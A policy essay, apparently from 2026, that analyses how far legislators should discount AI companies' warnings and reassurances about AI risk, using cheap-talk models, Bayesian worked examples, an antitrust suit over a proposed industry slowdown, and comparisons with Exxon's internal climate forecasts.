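| Nvidia, April 2025: a charge of up to $5.5 billion | Cost overstated | Against export controls | Yes | No |
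| Nvidia, 2025: no evidence of chip diversion | False by November | Against export controls | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, November 2025: "very small discoveries" in 2026 | Progress understated | Federal law overriding the states | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026: three break-ins | There were four | A regulator that can block models | No | Yes |

Eight of the eleven errors lean toward the company's position. A fair coin would come up heads at least eight times in eleven tosses about 11 percent of the time, so this pattern is suggestive at best. Several rows are also debatable. Nvidia gave its figure as an upper limit, OpenAI's forecast came true and was wrong only in being too conservative, and three rows come from Amodei alone. Without Nvidia, which isn't a developer, the count is six of nine.

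The sample also leaves out companies' predictions of what SB 1047 would cost, which can't be tested. Companies had more reason to distort these predictions than any of their other claims. If the predictions were exaggerated, the true lean is stronger than the table suggests.

Commercial interest could also produce this pattern, because seven of the eleven errors would also have helped the company's business. Predictions of fast AI progress support the case for regulation and also help sell AI. The lobbying and commercial explanations differ on only five of the rows. LeCun's skepticism, OpenAI's caution and Nvidia's high estimate fit the lobbying explanation, while Anthropic's withdrawn pledge and its first count of break-ins fit the commercial one.

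A company lobbying for strict rules, such as Anthropic, gains nothing in that campaign by promising more safety than it delivers or by finding too few of its own incidents. But it can gain customers, who want a supplier they can trust. Anthropic's warnings about AI in general and its reassurances about its own conduct may therefore err in opposite directions, and a single score for the company's honesty would hide both errors by averaging them.

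## What a match between claim and interest shows, and how far to discount a claim

Among the five developers, those that warned about AI mostly asked for binding rules, and those that played down the risk opposed them. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that any company had slanted its claims, because the same pattern can arise in several ways.

An executive may believe that AI is dangerous and lobby accordingly, or the company's interests may shape what the executive believes. Someone whose company gives its models away has an incentive to find the arguments for open models convincing, and may not notice this influence. People also join or found companies that suit their views. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic partly because of concerns about safety, which helps explain why both its staff and its lobbyists worry about AI. New evidence can also change a company's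 claims and its lobbying positions together, as the July 2026 break-in probably did at OpenAI.

These histories would produce somewhat different evidence. If interest shapes belief, an executive's views should shift as the business changes. If people pick companies that share their views, they should have held those views before taking the job. If new evidence changes people's minds, rivals' views should move in the same direction even when their interests differ. In practice, the same person often fits more than one history, and the public record has too little detail to tell the histories apart.

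A legislator can often leave the question of motive open, because a company's statement is evidence only to the extent that the company would be less likely to make it if it were false. A sincere believer who would warn about AI whatever the evidence showed is no more informative than a cynic who would do the same.

### Why free talk carries so little information

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing to make it and nobody punishes a lie. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) finds that when an expert and a decision-maker want different things, the expert can credibly report only a rough range this way. The ranges generally get finer as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

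A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a legislator wants a law exactly as strict as the danger warrants. A company knows the true value but always wants a law 10 points stricter, perhaps because strict laws hurt its rivals more. If the legislator took the company's word, a company that saw a danger of 40 would say 50. The legislator would learn to subtract 10, the company would start saying 60, and soon the legislator could no longer work out the danger from the company's exact numbers.

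A vaguer message can still be credible. Suppose the company says only whether the danger is above or below 30. The legislator responds to "below 30" with a law of strictness 15 and to "above 30" with one of 65, the middle of each range. A company that sees a danger of exactly 30 wants a law of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it has no preference between them. Below 30 it prefers the weaker law and above 30 the stricter one, so it tells the truth. If the company wanted a law 25 or more points too strict, even this vaguer message would not be credible, and the legislator should ignore it.

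In this example the company's reassurance is more precise than its warning, because "below 30" is a narrower range than "above 30." For a company that wants laws 10 points too weak, the dividing line moves to 70, and its warnings are more precise than its reassurances. This gives some theoretical support to the common-sense rule that a statement against the speaker's interest deserves more attention.

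In the model, the legislator knows the direction of the company's bias, but with AI developers that is often unclear. Anthropic, for example, wants customers to trust its products but also wants Congress to worry about them, so it may have reason either to understate or to overstate their risks.

Some statements do carry a penalty for lying. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) extends the model to experts who can also send a message that carries a penalty if falsified. As that penalty shrinks toward zero, the result approaches that of pure cheap talk. SB 53's maximum penalty is tiny for a leading developer, so the law's ban on misleading statements may not make companies' statements much more believable unless the damage to a company's reputation is far larger than the fine.

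A costly signal is a statement or act that would be expensive for the speaker if it were insincere. If a company pauses its own training while its rivals continue, it gives up sales, which few companies would do over a danger they had invented. A company that publishes an essay asking everyone to pause gives up very little until everyone agrees. Even a costly signal is evidence only that the company is sincere, and it could still be wrong about the danger.

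### Who gains from a rule

A company can want a rule that hurts it if the rule hurts its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. A compliance bill of $10 million a year is trivial for a leading developer but would take a fifth of a smaller developer's $50 million annual revenue.

A large company may not have to spend anything extra to comply with a law that requires what it already does. A former congressional staffer interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) thought that big companies might want to turn their existing practices into law for this reason, and because their competitors would have to catch up.

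The economist Bruce Yandle described a related pattern in 1983, using the example of laws in some American states that banned Sunday alcohol sales. According to the Independent Institute's summary, Baptists supported these laws because they thought alcohol was evil, and bootleggers supported them because the laws increased their illegal sales. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* argues that people often want the protection that regulation can give them. He thought industry and labor wanted protection "from competition, from technological change, and from losses" (reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 5093*, 2025).

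Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in his June 2023 essay, casting people worried about AI as the Baptists and executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers. But the presence of bootleggers doesn't show that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol. The theory helps explain which laws pass and what they look like. It is most useful for reading the details of a bill, such as who may act as an evaluator and who pays them, because a bootlegger's interests and a Baptist's are likely to differ there.

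Accusations of regulatory capture can also serve the accuser's interests. Wei and colleagues question whether some of them are sincere, particularly those from companies and investors who would rather not be regulated. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, so his claim matches his interests as closely as Amodei's does.

### Putting numbers on a warning

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much a warning should count. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that some danger is real. The company would warn about it with probability 0.9 if it were real, and with probability 0.6 if it weren't, because warnings bring attention or help its lobbying. After hearing the warning, the legislator should believe the danger is real with probability

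(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 39%

Now suppose that the warning would cost the company something substantial, such as a large contract. It would warn less often in either case, say with probability 0.5 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it weren't:

(0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 68%

These probabilities are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. But the example shows that the discount depends on how many times more likely the company is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it isn't. That ratio is 1.5 for the free warning and 5 for the costly one. If a company would say the same thing either way, the ratio is 1, and the legislator should stay at 30 percent. A warning should move the legislator below 30 percent only if the company is more likely to warn about false dangers than real ones. So people are wrong to conclude that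 a danger is fake just because a company profits from talking about it.

A company's silence is also evidence. If the company that warns readily said nothing, the probability that the danger is real would fall to about 10 percent. Silence from the company whose warnings hurt its own interests would lower it only to about 19 percent, because that company often keeps quiet about real dangers.

Several warnings are much stronger evidence than one only if the speakers decided separately to give them. Four independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability of 30 percent to 68 percent, as much as the single costly warning would. If the four companies share an incentive or follow one another's lead, their warnings together may be little stronger evidence than one.

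### The critics' case

In early 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of these experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. The usual complaint is that AI companies want strict rules in order to shut out competitors, but only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening.

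One of the doubters said that companies had no reason to build barriers yet because they had not turned AI into a successful business. That argument no longer holds, since Anthropic alone now takes in billions of dollars every quarter. The other said that barriers to entry matter little when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is still a good reason to doubt that a law is what keeps start-ups from competing at the frontier, though cheaper training will weaken it.

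The interviewees mentioned agenda-setting most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, ahead of ordinary advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. A company sets the agenda when it persuades officials which risks to discuss or offers its own safety framework as the natural starting point for a law. In nine interviews, experts brought up companies' control of information, such as withholding details about how they train their models. In only one did they mention flooding officials with material, which fits the finding by Tran and colleagues that businesses cite few sources in their comments. These counts reflect what experts considered important and don't measure how much any channel changed a law. Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

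*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes one way that real safety work can weaken regulation. Companies present their model evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, but call the science of evaluation too young to support a detailed law. OpenAI told the government in 2023 that these practices were "nascent," and Anthropic made the same point in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. The companies then fund more research, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific while the law is delayed.

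A company can sincerely believe that the science of AI evaluation is too young to support a law, and still delay the law by saying so. The argument that companies do this doesn't depend on the evaluations being useless or on anyone lying, which makes it harder to answer than the usual accusation. But the science might really have been too young in 2024, so readers need a way to tell a reason from an excuse. One test is whether the company says what evidence would be enough and accepts a binding rule once that evidence exists. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* suggests that much of the industry failed this test on SB 1047. It argues that government had already come to defer to industry's expertise on AI safety, and that much of the industry then fought even a narrow bill covering the most advanced models.

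In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says, but objects that every proposal in the September essay benefits Anthropic and that Anthropic can revise the proposals whenever they get in the way. The essay would have the industry adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public," and a delay would have been a very costly signal.

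Karpf is especially doubtful about evaluators with desks inside the company. He argues that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose fines. He has also seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects that an evaluator with the same skills and a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one. METR's first reports from inside Anthropic, published after he wrote, criticized the company's public wording, so the arrangement has not failed yet, but his worry about pay will take years to test.

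Sarah Shoker thinks the warnings draw attention away from more pressing dangers. In an Associated Press story republished by ABC News, her starkest example is that militaries already use AI systems to kill people. Her complaint is serious because legislators have limited time, but it applies to some companies more than others. Amodei's essay relied heavily on a hacking incident that had already happened. Anthropic has also been in a legal fight with the Pentagon since it sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web.

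Opponents of new AI laws also use the capture argument. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) predicts that companies like Google and Facebook will "shape the very rules meant to constrain them," and concludes that courts should mostly apply existing law on fraud, injury and contracts. Wei and colleagues have a similar worry but recommend more technical expertise in government, more transparency and independent funding. So a legislator who is convinced that companies will try to capture a regulator still has to decide whether to create one that is harder to capture or not create one at all.

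### The antitrust suit over the slowdown

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The suit dates most of the alleged coordination to September 12, the day Amodei published his essay. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis all responded favorably in public. The suit also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

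The economic theory behind the suit is sound. In a race, each company spends heavily because the others do. If all of them slow down together, each can save money on training without losing customers to a faster rival. A joint slowdown could therefore be profitable even if AI were perfectly safe, so offering to join one is weak evidence of concern. A company that slows down alone takes a loss. The plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down alone, or to their asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

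There is less public evidence of an actual agreement. Companies that form a cartel usually try to hide it, whereas Amodei published his proposal and suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman's reply is harder to defend, because he wrote that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or a law before starting work to reassure the public. A court would have to decide whether that work included an agreement to slow down or only safety measures that each company could take on its own.

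Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among the largest companies control its safety. He and Amodei could agree about the risk but disagree entirely about who should manage it.

The suit also affects how to count the September warnings. If the plaintiffs are right that the companies coordinated, the four endorsements are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Even if the companies didn't coordinate, three of the executives were responding to the first, so the endorsements were not fully independent.

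### Replies to the critics

If frightening people about AI were good for business, the largest technology companies should do it most. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in late 2024, collected their leaders' statements and found that nearly all dismissed the idea of extinction or avoided the subject. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped." Elon Musk was the only current head of such a company to say explicitly that AI threatened humanity's existence.

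The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* provides more systematic evidence. Researchers examined 100 news stories about four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture. The main arguments were that regulation stifles innovation and that rules are red tape. The study covers only what journalists reported around a few events and doesn't show what changed officials' minds, but it suggests that companies rely more on arguments that regulation is burdensome than on arguments that AI is dangerous.

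This is good evidence against the claim that the whole industry invented the danger, but weaker evidence against the claim that a particular start-up benefits from it. Microsoft and Amazon had enormous businesses before ChatGPT, while OpenAI and Anthropic had to persuade investors and engineers that an unproven technology would change the world.

The founders also worried about AI before they started their companies. In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He had no AI product to sell then, which is good evidence that he didn't invent the danger as marketing, though a sincere belief can become useful later. Obsolete notes that Altman started to play down extinction as OpenAI came closer to making a profit. In late 2023 he said, "I actually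 don't think we're all going to go extinct." We would expect this change if interest were shaping his beliefs, but he may also have found the models easier to control than he had feared.

The September warnings also brought the companies political hostility. President Trump called the talk of danger a hoax, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give the companies an antitrust exemption. Anthropic could have foreseen much of this hostility, because Sacks had accused the company in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. Trump asked why industry leaders would want regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but if he is right about the cost, the companies' request for regulation is a reason to believe them more. Investors evidently didn't expect bankruptcy, since they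 bought Anthropic's shares two months later.

The Pentagon dispute doesn't belong in this tally, although people sometimes include it. Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes a March order in which a judge sided with Anthropic over its designation as a supply chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation in September. The dispute has been expensive for Anthropic, but it concerned what the military could do with Claude. It therefore shows that the company will accept losses to keep its limits on use, not that it will do so to warn about catastrophe.

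### One warning and one reassurance

Amodei's September essay is a fair test of these ideas because its parts differ so much in their downsides for Anthropic. The warning that a swarm of agents might take over the internet had nearly no downside, apart from the political hostility. The offer to slow down also had little downside, because it depended on other companies doing the same. Letting METR into the company had a greater downside, since Anthropic did it alone and couldn't veto the reports.

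Jensen Huang's comments in a November 2023 profile, which Obsolete quotes, are an example of reassurance. He said that he had never worried about AI and that it was "no different than how microwaves work." His company, Nvidia, sells AI chips, so he had good reason to say this whether or not it was true.

The table starts from a 30 percent chance that AI agents will soon be able to do severe damage on their own. The other numbers are guesses meant to show where people disagree.

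| Statement | Chance of hearing it if the danger is real | Chance if it isn't | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's warning, to a skeptic | 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% |
| Amodei's warning, middle view | 0.8 | 0.4 | 46% |
| Amodei's warning, to a sympathizer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 68% |
| Huang's reassurance | 0.9 | 0.95 | 29% |
| A warning from Huang | 0.1 | 0.05 | 46% |

Karpf writes that nobody can read the essay neutrally, and the first three rows show why. The skeptic and the sympathizer can agree on every fact about AI and still end up 35 points apart, because they disagree about what Amodei would have written if the danger weren't real. The middle row seems the most reasonable. Amodei has warned for years, so another warning is less surprising, but his request for a slowdown was new and tied to a specific incident.

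Huang's reassurance is almost no evidence about the risk, because he would very probably have given it whether or not it was true. Discounting it doesn't imply that he is less honest than Amodei. If he ever gave a serious warning, it would count for about as much as Amodei's does on the middle view. A reassurance can count for more when it is specific. In April 2024, for example, Zuckerberg said that nothing he or others in the field were working on over the next year came close to posing existential risks, a claim that had a deadline and held up.

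Outside testing is usually better evidence than either kind of statement. Suppose a test detects a real danger nine times in ten and gives a false alarm one time in ten when there is no danger. A positive result would raise a 30 percent estimate that the danger is real to 79 percent. The company's statements matter most where no outsider can run such a test.

### What internal documents can add

Public statements can show that a company was wrong or inconsistent, but they seldom show what it privately believed. Exxon is the best-known case in which researchers could compare a company's public statements with its private beliefs. In 2015 journalists found company memos, the earliest from 1977, in which Exxon's scientists warned executives about global warming. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) then scored the company's forecasts much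 as one would score an AI executive's.

"Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections" examines 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by the company's researchers, and identifies 16 temperature projections dated from 1977 to 2003. It compares each projection with the warming that followed, and counts it as accurate if the difference was within the margin of error. By this standard, 63 to 83 percent of the projections were accurate, depending on the method. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists projected. In public, though, the company exaggerated the uncertainty and disparaged climate models.

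The comparison was possible because the private forecasts had numbers and dates that the researchers could check against decades of temperature records. One limit is that five of the 12 documents with projections were published scientific papers, so Exxon hadn't hidden everything its scientists knew. Another is that two of the three researchers have advised on lawsuits against the industry or supported campaigns against it, though anyone can check their calculations against the documents.

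No comparable set of documents from an AI developer seems to be public. If one appears, private forecasts of less risk than the company warns of publicly would support the marketing theory, while forecasts of more risk would make the company look more like Exxon.

The fullest record so far of what AI company leaders said in private comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the emails that OpenAI released in response. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should develop it first. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote that the company should share less of its work as it got closer to building powerful AI, because openness could help someone unscrupulous build an unsafe system. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for a while, partly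 because it helped with recruiting.

These emails are evidence that OpenAI's founders discussed the danger seriously among themselves. They also show that its public commitment to openness was partly a recruiting tool. But Altman was seeking the support of Musk, who was already known for his fears about AI, so even in a private email he had a reason to write what Musk wanted to hear.

Secondhand accounts also point to private motives for playing down AI's risks. Obsolete cites a book by the journalist Cade Metz, which describes a 2014 meeting where Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm with AI. Zuckerberg could have thought the warnings both false and bad for business, so this doesn't show that he secretly believed them. One anonymous employee of a leading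 AI company, who has a stake in the answer, told Obsolete that after many private conversations they thought the founders' concern was usually genuine.

More recent evidence comes from outsiders with legal or contractual access. METR found that Anthropic expressed more doubt in its private risk report than in its public one about how much AI was speeding up its research. Huang revealed under questioning by senators that he had known of a smuggling investigation when he denied there was any evidence of smuggling. In both cases, the private record was more worrying than the public statement. Two cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and evaluators and senators look for such gaps. Still, these cases don't fit well with the theory that companies privately think everything is fine.

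Lawsuits could soon produce much more evidence. If the companies fail to get the antitrust case dismissed, the plaintiffs can ask for messages that executives exchanged around September 12, and California can ask for what OpenAI's staff said about its test environments before July. The most useful documents would be dated forecasts with probabilities, written for colleagues who had to plan around them. Without waiting for a trial, legislators could ask each company, in confidence, for the internal forecast it was using on the day its chief executive testified.
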